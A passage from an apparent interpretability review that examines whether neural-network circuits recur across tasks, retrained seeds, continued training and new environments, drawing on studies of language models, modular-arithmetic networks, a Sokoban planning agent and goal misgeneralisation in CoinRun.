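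MLP blocks alone can raise the overlap between two circuits well above the simple chance baseline. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks and 672 heads. If two circuits each contained all 28 blocks and 42 randomly chosen heads, or 10% of the components, they would share the 28 blocks and about three heads. Their overlap would be 0.28, compared with 0.05 if all the components were chosen at random.

The small number of MLP blocks also makes the specificity gap harder to interpret. Gemma 2 2B has only 26, and about 22 of the 24 components in a typical example's circuit were MLP blocks. Two unrelated tasks, Boolean logic and the indirect-object task, had identical circuits in the Gemma models. A model that loses nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at every task, and then the gap would be close to zero however the model organises its tasks. Smaller circuits are a fairer test, and the lack of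 specificity mostly persisted when Li and Subramani kept 5% of the components instead of 10%. At 1%, however, the circuit for addition was specific in most models.

Addition was also the exception in a comparison of the components that two tasks share with those that only one uses. For the other five tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the components exclusive to one task reduced performance on other tasks at least as much as on that task. By contrast, removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Some tasks may therefore have their own components even at the coarse scale.

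### Why neurons recur so little

At the fine scale, the circuits of different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two sets of science questions, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. Those two sets come from the same benchmark, so neuron overlap seems to reflect real similarity between tasks. However, a circuit that covers only 4% of what the network uses on each example is a poor description of how the network does the task.

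Reuse was also low in Gemma 2 2B when Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to have one meaning each. A single neuron can have several unrelated meanings, and this might have explained the low reuse of neurons. But the features were about as specific as the neurons. Average reuse rose only from 9.4% with neurons to 17.3% with features, and most of that increase came from addition.

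The indirect-object task suggests another reason. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features shared by most of the task's examples, the model still chose the right name every time, but the probability of the right name fell sharply when they removed each example's own most important features. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

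An agent could work in the same way. Suppose the fetching agent has one neuron for each square where the requested object might be, and each neuron makes a step towards its square more likely. The agent follows the same rule in every room, but uses a different neuron depending on where the object is. A search would find a different neuron in each room, so reuse would be low. The analyst would see the rule only by grouping neurons that do the same job for different squares.

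### Two methods, two circuits

Coarse EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an overlap of 0.56, and RelP circuits for different tasks have an overlap of about 0.38. Both are higher than the overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task (0.23).

One reason is that the methods tend to select different components. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG circuits on average, while RelP circuits contained many more attention heads. Two EAP-IG circuits may therefore be similar partly because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks.

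### From shared parts to a shared algorithm

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including those of GPT-2 Medium and of string edits, treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent's circuits for finding red and blue objects share most of their neurons. An analyst removes the shared neurons and also tests the agent on a third task, walking to an exit, which doesn't involve finding an object.

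| What the shared neurons do | Fall on red | Fall on blue | Fall on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the requested object | 60 points | 60 points | 5 points |
| Detect walls and free squares | 60 points | 60 points | 60 points |

Red and blue could overlap by the same amount in both rows, but only the first row supports the idea of a shared fetching circuit. In the second row, the two tasks share neurons because any task in that room would need them.

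Merullo and colleagues partly answer this objection. They traced circuits for two other tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The circuit for comparing years had 18 components, of which three were also in the indirect-object circuit and four in the circuit for coloured objects. The circuit for naming capital cities had 16 components, of which four were in both. An overlap of 0.78 is therefore not typical of pairs of tasks in the model. They also left MLP blocks out of their two main circuits, and MLP blocks accounted for most of the overlap that Li and Subramani found.

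Still, the four components that the capital-city circuit shares with both others are all mover heads. These heads seem to copy whatever the task requires, whether a name, a colour or a capital, so finding them in all three circuits reveals little about how the model decides what to copy. The stronger evidence for a shared algorithm is that editing the inhibition heads changed the mover heads' behaviour as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

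A similar test would work for the fetching agent. Suppose the analyst thinks the shared neurons represent where the requested object is, whatever its colour. She records their activations while the agent looks for a red object in the north, and copies them into a run where it looks for a blue object in the south. The agent should turn north if she is right, but not if the neurons represent red and blue targets in different ways. Only this second kind of test can distinguish a shared computation from two computations that happen to use the same neurons.

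### A policy trained on several tasks

Liu and colleagues tested reuse directly in policies by learning a separate weight mask for each target in their MiniGrid and HoloOcean networks. They then counted how many of the weights left after pruning were in every task's mask and how many were in only one.

| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.8% | 33.4% |
| Remaining weights that all tasks share | 96.8% | 98.2% |
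| Remaining weights that one task uses | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Share of those attached to the task label | 81% | 85% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks share much of their knowledge across tasks and distinguish tasks mainly by the task label, the inputs that specify the target. This is plausible, but the figures support it less strongly than they seem to.

The masks removed few weights, so even random masks of the same size would overlap heavily. Two random masks that each keep 87% of the weights would have an overlap of 0.77. With four random masks, one for each MiniGrid task, nearly every weight would be in at least one mask and about 57% ($0.87^4$) would be in all four. The actual figure was 97%, well above chance. But learned masks are not random, and a search that only deletes weights with no effect on any task will produce nearly identical masks however the network works.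 Liu and colleagues argue that the shared weights must be useful because pruning would otherwise have removed them. However, how much pruning removes depends on the size of the penalty, and a larger penalty might leave smaller masks with less in common.

The result for the task label follows largely from how the label works. When the agent has to fetch red objects, the blue input is 0, so a weight attached to that input has no effect on the Q-values. The penalty therefore removes the weight from the red mask, and it can remain only in the blue one. Any network with this kind of label would show the same pattern, even if it computed everything else separately for each colour. Excluding the label's weights, only about 0.3% of the remaining weights in MiniGrid and 0.2% in HoloOcean belong to a single task.

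The label also complicates a behavioural test. Liu and colleagues ran each MiniGrid subnetwork on the other tasks, and most did best on their own task, though the blue one was weaker and less consistent. Part of the reason may be that the red subnetwork lacks the weights that carry the blue label. Restoring all the label weights and rerunning the test would show whether the rest of the subnetwork can fetch blue objects. If the red subnetwork then fetched them as well as the full network does, the case for a shared circuit would be much stronger.

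In HoloOcean, the full network had converged on a mediocre policy that performed about equally well for every target. If the vehicle mostly ignores which creature it is looking for, its behaviour will differ little between creatures, so the masks will be almost the same. The 98% overlap in that network is therefore weak evidence that a competent policy would share as much across tasks.

The tasks also differ only in the target. An agent that can see objects, avoid walls and walk to a chosen square needs only one more piece of information to fetch blue objects instead of red ones, so one would expect a lot of sharing. A more informative test would be to train one policy to fetch objects, open doors and avoid moving obstacles, and to prune it until performance begins to fall. If the policy has a circuit for fetching, the masks for red and blue should overlap more with each other than either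 does with the mask for doors, and about as much as two masks for red that start from different discovery seeds.

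## Do separate training runs, and further training, produce the same circuit?

An analyst who retrains an agent from a new seed can't compare the old and new circuits by neuron number, because hidden neurons can swap places without changing what the network does. A layer of 64 neurons has about $10^{89}$ equivalent orderings.

### Matching units by what they do

The analyst therefore has to match neurons by their behaviour. She can run both agents on the same recorded observations and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Half the observations should come from each agent, because each visits situations that the other may never reach. Correlation is a better measure than the difference between activations, because a ReLU neuron's scale is arbitrary, like its index. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the rest of the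 network unaffected.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three algorithms that reorder one network's units to line up with another's. In one experiment, they aligned two ResNets (a common type of convolutional network) trained separately to classify small photographs. They could then blend the two networks' weights in any proportion without raising the loss, which suggests that matched units have related functions. But they also found a counterexample, so reordering doesn't always allow such blending, and blending whole networks doesn't test any particular circuit.

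Matching can also make unrelated attention heads look similar by chance. Suppose the similarity between unrelated heads is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If an analyst compares a head with eight unrelated heads and keeps the best match, the similarity of that match will average about 0.64. With 64 unrelated heads, the average rises to about 0.73. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two heads are related until the analyst has applied the same matching to unrelated heads.

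The comparison also depends on whether two heads in one network can share a match in the other. Suppose all eight heads in one layer of network A attend to the previous token, but only one head in that layer of network B does. If matches can be shared, all eight of A's heads match that one head perfectly, and the layers look identical. One-to-one matching would leave seven of A's heads with poor matches.

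### One procedure with different ingredients

Some of the first careful comparisons of training seeds used networks small enough to reverse-engineer. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine the operations of a mathematical group. For example, there are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and carrying out one reordering after another has the same effect as some single reordering. The network receives two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, and has to name the combination, $ab$. According to the paper, it does so in three steps:

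1. The first layer turns $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, which multiply in the same way as the operations combine.
2. The hidden neurons compute the product $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The trace is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

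On a 12-hour clock, the matrices are rotations of 30 degrees per hour, and the trace is twice the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate answer. For 10 + 3, the angle is 0 degrees for candidate 1, which scores 2. It is 30 degrees for candidate 2, which scores 1.73, and 180 degrees for candidate 7, which scores −2.

Most groups have several sets of matrices that would work in these steps, and a network can use any combination of them. For the five objects, the simplest useful set, called "sign", uses a single number, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Sign can't identify the answer alone, because it always leaves 60 of the 120 candidates tied. The "standard" set of 4×4 matrices can identify the answer without the other sets.

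Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on this problem with different seeds. Most commonly, a network used two sets, typically sign and standard. Some networks used more than two, and some used another four-dimensional set or a five-dimensional one. The networks usually learned smaller matrices first. The researchers also trained networks on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same three steps every time.

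In the network they studied most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons handled the standard set, 7 handled the sign, and 2 were always off. When the researchers removed the standard part of $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. A network that used 5×5 matrices instead would follow the same three steps, but its neurons would have no good match among those 119. Whether the two networks have "the same circuit" therefore depends on how abstractly one describes it. (As noted earlier, later analyses disputed parts of the three-step account.)

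### Two ways to add on a clock

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks can also differ in the procedure they learn. The networks added numbers on a clock with 59 hours. For clock arithmetic, the procedure that Chughtai and colleagues describe amounts to adding two angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Some of their networks used a different algorithm, which they call Pizza.

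The Pizza algorithm places both numbers on a circle and takes the point midway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint is in the direction of 2. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4 (16 minus 12), and their midpoint is in the direction of 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so a network can read off the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 11 and 5, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross.

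The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 0.87 for 1 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, and 0 for 11 and 5. So one can tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the network's confidence in the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. In one network without ordinary attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%.

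This network compensated for its weakness by using several circles with different spacings, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six. A network with ordinary attention, which used the Clock algorithm, needed only three circles to reach 100%.

Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by training many networks with the attention mechanism weakened by different amounts. Networks with weak attention mostly learned Pizza, and those with strong attention mostly learned Clock. In wider networks, the switch from Pizza to Clock came at a higher level of attention. Near the switch, some networks may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

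By a strict test, most networks used neither Clock nor Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Some of the rest may have used a distorted version of Clock or Pizza, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Since the results depended largely on the architecture, the study is weaker evidence about what happens when only the seed changes.

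*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 5 and by 7 together identify any whole number from 0 to 34. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and groups with different spacings together identify the sum. The paper shows much the same pattern in a Clock network.

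This may well be right, but the more abstract description supports fewer predictions. For example, it doesn't imply that a Pizza network struggles with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. To predict where a particular network would fail, one would still have to find out which version it used.

### Attention heads across retrained language models

The networks in these studies each did one small sum. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained ordinary language models on ordinary text. They covered 26 architectures, from two layers up to GPT-2 small with its 12, and trained each of the smaller ones 50 times and GPT-2 small five times per setting. They then measured how reliably each attention head reappeared:

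1. Run two networks on the same prompt. For each head, record how much attention every token pays to every earlier token, and string these numbers into one long vector.
2. Compare head $i$ in the first network with head $j$ in the second by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the patterns are the same. Average over 100 prompts to get $\bar{s}_{ij}$.
3. Keep the best match for head $i$ among all the heads in the same layer of the second network.
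4. Repeat with every other retrained network and average the results.

With $N$ networks, the stability of head $i$ in network $m$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_j \, \bar{s}_{ij}^{\,(m,n)}$$

For example, if a head's best matches in three other networks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its stability is 0.8. The method doesn't search for circuits, so differences between discovery seeds can't affect the score.

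In a model with eight layers, the average stability of the heads was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the output. Deeper models had a larger dip, and in models with 8 or 12 layers the least stable layer was usually near the middle. Removing unstable heads tended to do relatively more damage in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. If this holds up, some of the heads an analyst would most want to understand are the hardest to find again after retraining.

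The matching method may partly explain why stability differs between layers. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within one network and found that heads in the early and late layers resemble each other, while those in the middle are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer attend to much the same tokens, any one is a good match for any other, but a middle-layer head with an unusual pattern has only one possible counterpart. Letting heads match across layers raised scores slightly, which the researchers attribute to the larger choice of candidates, but the middle layers were still the least stable.

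Prompt length affects the score too. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row of attention. Two heads therefore can't have a similarity below $1/n$ on a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues think longer prompts give heads more room to differ, but part of the fall could be due to this lower minimum.

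Their most practical result is that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can make heads more stable. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The researchers therefore retrained all the models with AdamW, a version of the usual training algorithm that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Heads became clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, while the models predicted text about as well as before. Shallow models with MLP blocks improved little. A similar experiment on small policies would take little compute.

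The residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, was more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues compared it between networks using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. This requires no matching, because rotating or reordering the activations doesn't change the score. But the heads and the residual stream are scored on different scales, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. The residual stream also carries the input tokens, which are the same for both networks, and this alone could make the two networks look alike.

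Even a perfect match between attention patterns would not show that two networks have the same circuit, because an attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it copies or which later components use the result. By this measure, the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small could look like good matches, although they have opposite effects on the output. Conversely, if one head in network A does a job that two heads share in network B, that head's stability will be low even though both networks may compute the same thing. To settle the question, researchers would have to find the circuit for a particular behaviour in each retrained model, then test the circuits by ablation.

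### Five Sokoban agents

For policies, the most direct evidence comes from the Sokoban agent, which stores its plan in path channels and extends it using kernels (small grids of weights). Taufeeque and colleagues mostly analysed one network, then looked for the same parts in four others trained from different seeds.

They automated the labelling because inspecting every channel by hand again would have been slow. For each channel, they measured how well its activation at a square predicted that a box or the agent would later move in a given direction from there. They allowed for channels that store this information a square or two away, or as negative values. They labelled a channel if its AUC was above 0.95, and counted it as long-term if it was better at predicting moves 50 steps ahead than the next move. This method avoids the numbering problem, because a channel's label depends only on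 what it predicts.

| Network | Planning channels | For boxes | For the agent | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38 | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Second | 28 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Third | 36 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Fourth | 35 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Fifth | 33 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

Each of the five networks had between 28 and 38 planning channels out of 96, with a mean of 34.0. Each also had three or four channels that marked the agent's next action on the agent's square, and three or four that copied that action across the grid.

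The exact counts are not very reliable. In the first network, hand labelling found 20 channels for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combined several directions. The automatic method has no combined category, and presumably counts some of those 29 as box channels. Its labels for box and agent channels had an F1 score of 73.7% against the hand labels. The second network's lower count could therefore reflect a real difference, or channels that fell just short of the threshold.

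The kernels are better evidence because they show how the plan grows, as well as where the network stores it. In all five networks, the averaged kernels extended paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. In most of them, channels for the same direction strengthened each other and channels for different directions competed. But averages can hide variation between individual kernels. In the first network, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the ideal pattern in many of the kernels for downward movement, but not in most of them.

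This is a real replication, because the search could have found nothing. Training produced the same kind of representation in all five networks, even though each agent played its training levels differently. But the analysis of the first network guided the search. The automatic method looks for channels that predict movements, so it would miss any other mechanism that a new network used alongside them. The researchers also didn't repeat their ablations and edits on the other four networks, so they showed that these networks contain the parts, but not that the agents depend on them to the same extent.

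All five agents share an architecture and a game, and both may push training towards this solution. Each activation belongs to a square of the board, and a 3×3 kernel can carry information only one square at a time, so a plan that spreads from square to square is natural to learn. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer or a different convolutional network might learn another algorithm. They already report results for one such network, a ResNet without memory that solves 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent agent. If the ResNet also had path channels, that would be good evidence that the game itself favours this kind of plan.

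### What changes as training goes on

Engineers often continue training a network instead of starting again. Each neuron then keeps its index, so an analyst can compare circuits neuron by neuron, but the circuit may still move to different neurons.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked one part of the first Sokoban network through 2 billion training steps. They averaged the weights that connect each direction's box channels to themselves, and the weights that connect them to other directions, and combined the two averages into one score:

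$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

The score was about −1 at first, when both averages were close to zero. It reached +1 after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training, and stayed there, so this structure emerged early, like the DreamerV3 subnetworks. But the score is +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, so values of 0.005 and −0.002 score the same as 0.5 and −0.2, which is roughly where the network ended up. By 19 million steps the weights had the right signs, but they may not yet have been strong enough to decide between two routes.

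There is much more evidence from language models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task, in models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training on 300 billion tokens.

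In the model with 160 million parameters, individual heads changed roles during training. One head in the fifth layer became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, another head replaced the main one for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". The model's performance stayed about the same throughout. A monitor attached to the fifth-layer head would have stopped working a tenth of the way through training, with no sign of trouble in the model's output.

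The overall algorithm changed much less. At each stage, the researchers identified the heads that filled each role and measured how much of the behaviour depended on them. Suppose ablating the heads that directly promote the right name or suppress the wrong one lowers the model's preference for the right name by 2.1, and ablating everything that could affect the output lowers it by 3.0. The score for that step of the algorithm is then 70%. The actual scores for this step stayed above 70%, and those for the two earlier steps were generally above 50%, with no sudden shifts when heads swapped roles. This is good evidence that the main algorithm survived, but whatever accounts for the rest of the behaviour could have changed.

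The same steps appeared in models of different sizes, with some variation. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, which all the larger models used. In every Pythia size examined, name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion training tokens. A small model can therefore be a useful guide to a larger one on this task. But the larger circuits contained more components, so an analyst couldn't simply reuse the small model's list of heads.

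Tigges and colleagues also measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits found at different stages of training. Larger models had higher and steadier overlaps, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" sometimes changed substantially even late in training. Some of this change may come from the search for circuits, which gives varying results even for a fixed network. A slight change in the weights could also move borderline components in or out of the circuit. Repeating the search at each stage would show how much of the change comes from the search itself.

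The researchers tested the algorithm's stability only on the indirect-object task, and they warn that the result may not hold for harder tasks, which a network can solve in more ways. All the Pythia models also learned from the same text. A policy's training data changes as the policy improves, so an agent that learns to open doors starts to see new rooms. A policy's circuits may therefore change more during training than a language model's.

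Fine-tuning trains an already trained model on new material. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts such as which box contains the apple. Language models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this. The study found that mainly the same circuit performs the task before and after fine-tuning, by tracking the position of the right entity in the text. The circuit components identified in the original model, when run in the fine-tuned models, did better than the entire original model. Fine-tuning had made these components better at using information about position.

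For someone who monitors a model, this is the most encouraging case so far, because the list of components found before the update still works after it. But the case covers only one behaviour, which the original model already had. If fine-tuning teaches a model something new, there may be no existing circuit to improve.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of training closer to the way policies learn. They compared ten language models before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms, including some that learn from fixed examples. In most cases only 5 to 30% of the weights had changed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed 85 to 94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all the weight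 matrices and were not concentrated in particular layers.

A weight counts as "unchanged" here if it differed by no more than 0.00001. The models also store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.01 can move only in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller updates may not change the stored value.

Reinforcement learning itself may not be the main reason that so few weights changed. About 91% of the weights stayed the same when Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers it had generated, but only about 7% did when they used DPO, one of the seven algorithms, on text unlike the model's own. They conclude that the main factor is how close the training data is to what the model already produces. A small policy that learns from scratch doesn't start from a trained model, so we shouldn't expect its training to leave most weights unchanged.

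They then trained the same model twice with different seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The Jaccard overlap was 0.43, compared with 0.22 by chance. In a tougher test, the two runs differed in seed, dataset and algorithm, and they changed different numbers of weights. The weights changed in both runs made up 59.1% of the smaller set and 33.2% of the larger, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% by chance.

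So the changes are far from random, but the result is less relevant to universality than it sounds. Both runs started from the same trained model, with the same initial weights despite the different seeds, so they already shared most of their structure. The comparison of seeds also seems to have used DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the runs would not have gathered their own data as an exploring agent does.

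In a further experiment, the researchers went back to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and trained it again, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The resulting model was almost the same as the first run's and did as well or better on their tests. This shows that the other weights didn't need to change, but the model may still need them, since the researchers only froze them and did not remove them.

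For this reason, the set of changed weights is not a circuit. Suppose an agent's preference for turning left is

$$L = w_1 w_2 x$$

where $x$ is 1 when a red object is on the left. Before further training, $w_1$ is 2 and $w_2$ is 0.1, so $L$ is 0.2. Training raises $w_2$ to 0.5, and $L$ becomes 1. It also nudges a third weight, $w_3$, which has no effect on this behaviour. The changed weights are $w_2$ and $w_3$, but the circuit is $w_1$ and $w_2$. Deleting $w_1$ would destroy the behaviour although training never touched it, while deleting $w_3$ would make no difference. A circuit also belongs to a particular behaviour, and one round of reinforcement learning can alter many behaviours at once.

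To find which changes matter, an analyst could reset some of the changed weights to their old values and see whether the new behaviour disappears. In the example, resetting $w_2$ would bring $L$ back to 0.2, and resetting $w_3$ would have no effect. She would then know what training had added, but would still need an ablation to find the role of $w_1$.

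## Does a circuit stay the same when the environment changes?

Suppose an engineer moves the trained fetching agent from small rooms to large ones without changing its weights. The circuit for fetching red objects may still work. It may instead run exactly as before but send the agent to the wrong place, or other components may now control the agent's behaviour. Someone monitoring the circuit can still tell what the agent is pursuing if the circuit is misdirecting it, but not if other components have taken over.

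The agent's success rate falls whether the circuit is misdirected or replaced. To tell which has happened, the analyst has to run the old circuit on its own in the large rooms and compare its actions with the full network's, even where the network is wrong. She should then remove the circuit and see whether the mistakes continue.

| What happened | The circuit alone | The agent without the circuit |
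|---|---|---|
| Still works | Acts like the full network and fetches red objects | Stops fetching them |
| Misdirected | Acts like the full network and makes the same mistakes | Stops making those mistakes |
| Replaced | Acts unlike the full network | Keeps making the mistakes |

For example, suppose the full agent fetches the red object in only 20% of large rooms. If the circuit alone picks the same action as the full agent on 97% of steps, the circuit is probably misdirected. If they agree on only 55% of steps, and the circuit alone fetches the object in 70% of rooms, other components are overriding a circuit that still works. Learned priors seem to override look-ahead in the chess network in a similar way.

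### The right skill and the wrong target

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives the best-known examples of agents that go wrong in this way. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong target. The maze-solving mouse that heads for the top-right corner is another example.

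This behaviour fits two explanations. The agent may have steered towards the end of the level all along and never used the coin, in which case the same misdirected circuit runs in both kinds of level. Or it may have steered by the coin in training but also had a weaker tendency to run right, in which case a different circuit took over when the coin appeared in an unfamiliar place.

To test whether the agent follows the coin or just runs right, an analyst can put the two signals in conflict inside the network. She leaves the coin at the end of an ordinary level, but replaces the activations of the components that detect it with their activations from a scene in which the coin is behind the agent. If the agent turns back, it was following the coin. If it keeps running right, she should check that the same edit can change the agent's actions in some other situation before concluding that the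 coin never mattered. Ablating these components is a weaker test, because an agent that normally follows the coin might still reach the end by falling back on a habit of running right.

She should also test the steering and jumping components separately. The circuit for jumping over a gap probably carries over to the new levels under either explanation, so a single overlap score for the whole agent could be high even if the part that chooses the target had changed.

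### What the training levels have in common

Goal misgeneralisation became less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. This fits *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of CoinRun from 2020, in which Hilton and colleagues proposed that agents develop interpretable features if, and only if, their training levels are diverse enough.

Agents trained on more levels did better on levels they had never seen, and their features were easier for people to interpret. A plausible reason is that an agent trained on few levels can memorise when to jump from irrelevant details, such as the background pattern, while an agent trained on thousands does better by detecting the obstacle itself.

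The study is suggestive, but it covers one game, relies on human judgements of what is interpretable, and examines features rather than circuits. It also doesn't show whether diversity is enough by itself. The number of levels is a crude measure of diversity because what varies between them matters. Thousands of CoinRun levels can have different obstacles but always place the coin at the end. An agent trained on them could have clear, reliable features for obstacles and still pursue the wrong target.

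### Sokoban on larger levels

The Sokoban agent plans by extending paths from square to square. It was trained only on 10×10 levels, whose outer squares are always walls, so it had at most 8×8 squares to move in. Its convolutional layers can process a level of any size, but its final block works only on 10×10 levels. In 2024, the researchers therefore replaced that block with a linear probe that has only 135 parameters and reads the next action from the last recurrent layer. The agent could then solve levels two to three times larger in area.

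This is good evidence that the planning circuit still works at that size, but not that the whole policy does, because the step from plan to action is new. The probe predicted the original block's choice only 77.9% of the time. Many of the differences are probably harmless, since the agent can walk to a box by several routes, but one wrong push can ruin a level. A failure on a large level could therefore come from the probe even if the plan was right.

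The agent failed on some large levels, including a 16×16 level with a long zig-zag path. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the path-extending kernels by 1.2, the agent solved this level and similar ones of up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level, which has 16 times the area of the levels it trained on.

Their explanation is that stronger kernels keep long paths stable. To see why a small change could matter so much, suppose that each square passes on 80% of its activation to the next. After eight squares, 17% of the signal is left, but after 30 squares only 0.1% is. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, and 29% of the signal then survives 30 squares. With a factor of 1.4, the signal grows until the network's activation function limits it. (These percentages are made up, and the real network also has kernels that stop paths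 and make them compete.)

If this is right, the circuit was running on the zig-zag level but was too weak to finish the path. The edit's success supports this, because the researchers used their account of the circuit to choose which weights to strengthen. However, the stronger kernels might also have overridden some other mechanism that had taken over. One could test for this by ablating the path channels on large levels before strengthening the kernels, to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The case would also be stronger if scaling unrelated weights by the same amount didn't help. Solving one 40×40 level shows that levels of that size can be solved, but doesn't establish a success rate.

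Larger levels keep the same rules, so they mostly test whether the circuit works over longer distances. Changing the rules would be a harder test. The kernels encode that a pushed box moves one square. If boxes instead slid until they hit something, the same kernels would produce paths that no box could follow. The agent might then make confident but useless pushes, which would be a clear case of a misdirected circuit. If the agent learned the new rules through further training, researchers would need to find out whether training had adjusted the old kernels or built something else.

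### Stability across kinds of input

There are more measurements from language models, where an analyst can change the inputs systematically and search for the circuit each time. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks and asks whether a model uses the same circuit for all of them. Sun's circuits have no cut-off between edges that are in and edges that are out. Every edge $e$ gets a score for each subtask $s$, which is how much ablating it changes a performance measure $L$ on average:

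$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\left[\,L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\,\right]$$

$M$ is the full model and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without that edge. Sun then compares two subtasks by Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if their scores put the edges in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A model is $\varepsilon$-stable if

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[\,\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\,\right] > \varepsilon$$

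where $S$ is a way of dividing the task into subtasks and the analyst chooses which divisions to consider. Common subtasks count for more in the average.

The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B on addition problems. Each number had between one and eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. When Sun linked every pair of subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, they fell into about five groups:

- the numbers are equally long
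- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

This model didn't seem to use the same circuit for $a + b$ and $b + a$, although a model that had fully learned addition could, since the two sums are equal. It also tended to be more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. Within a group, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer.

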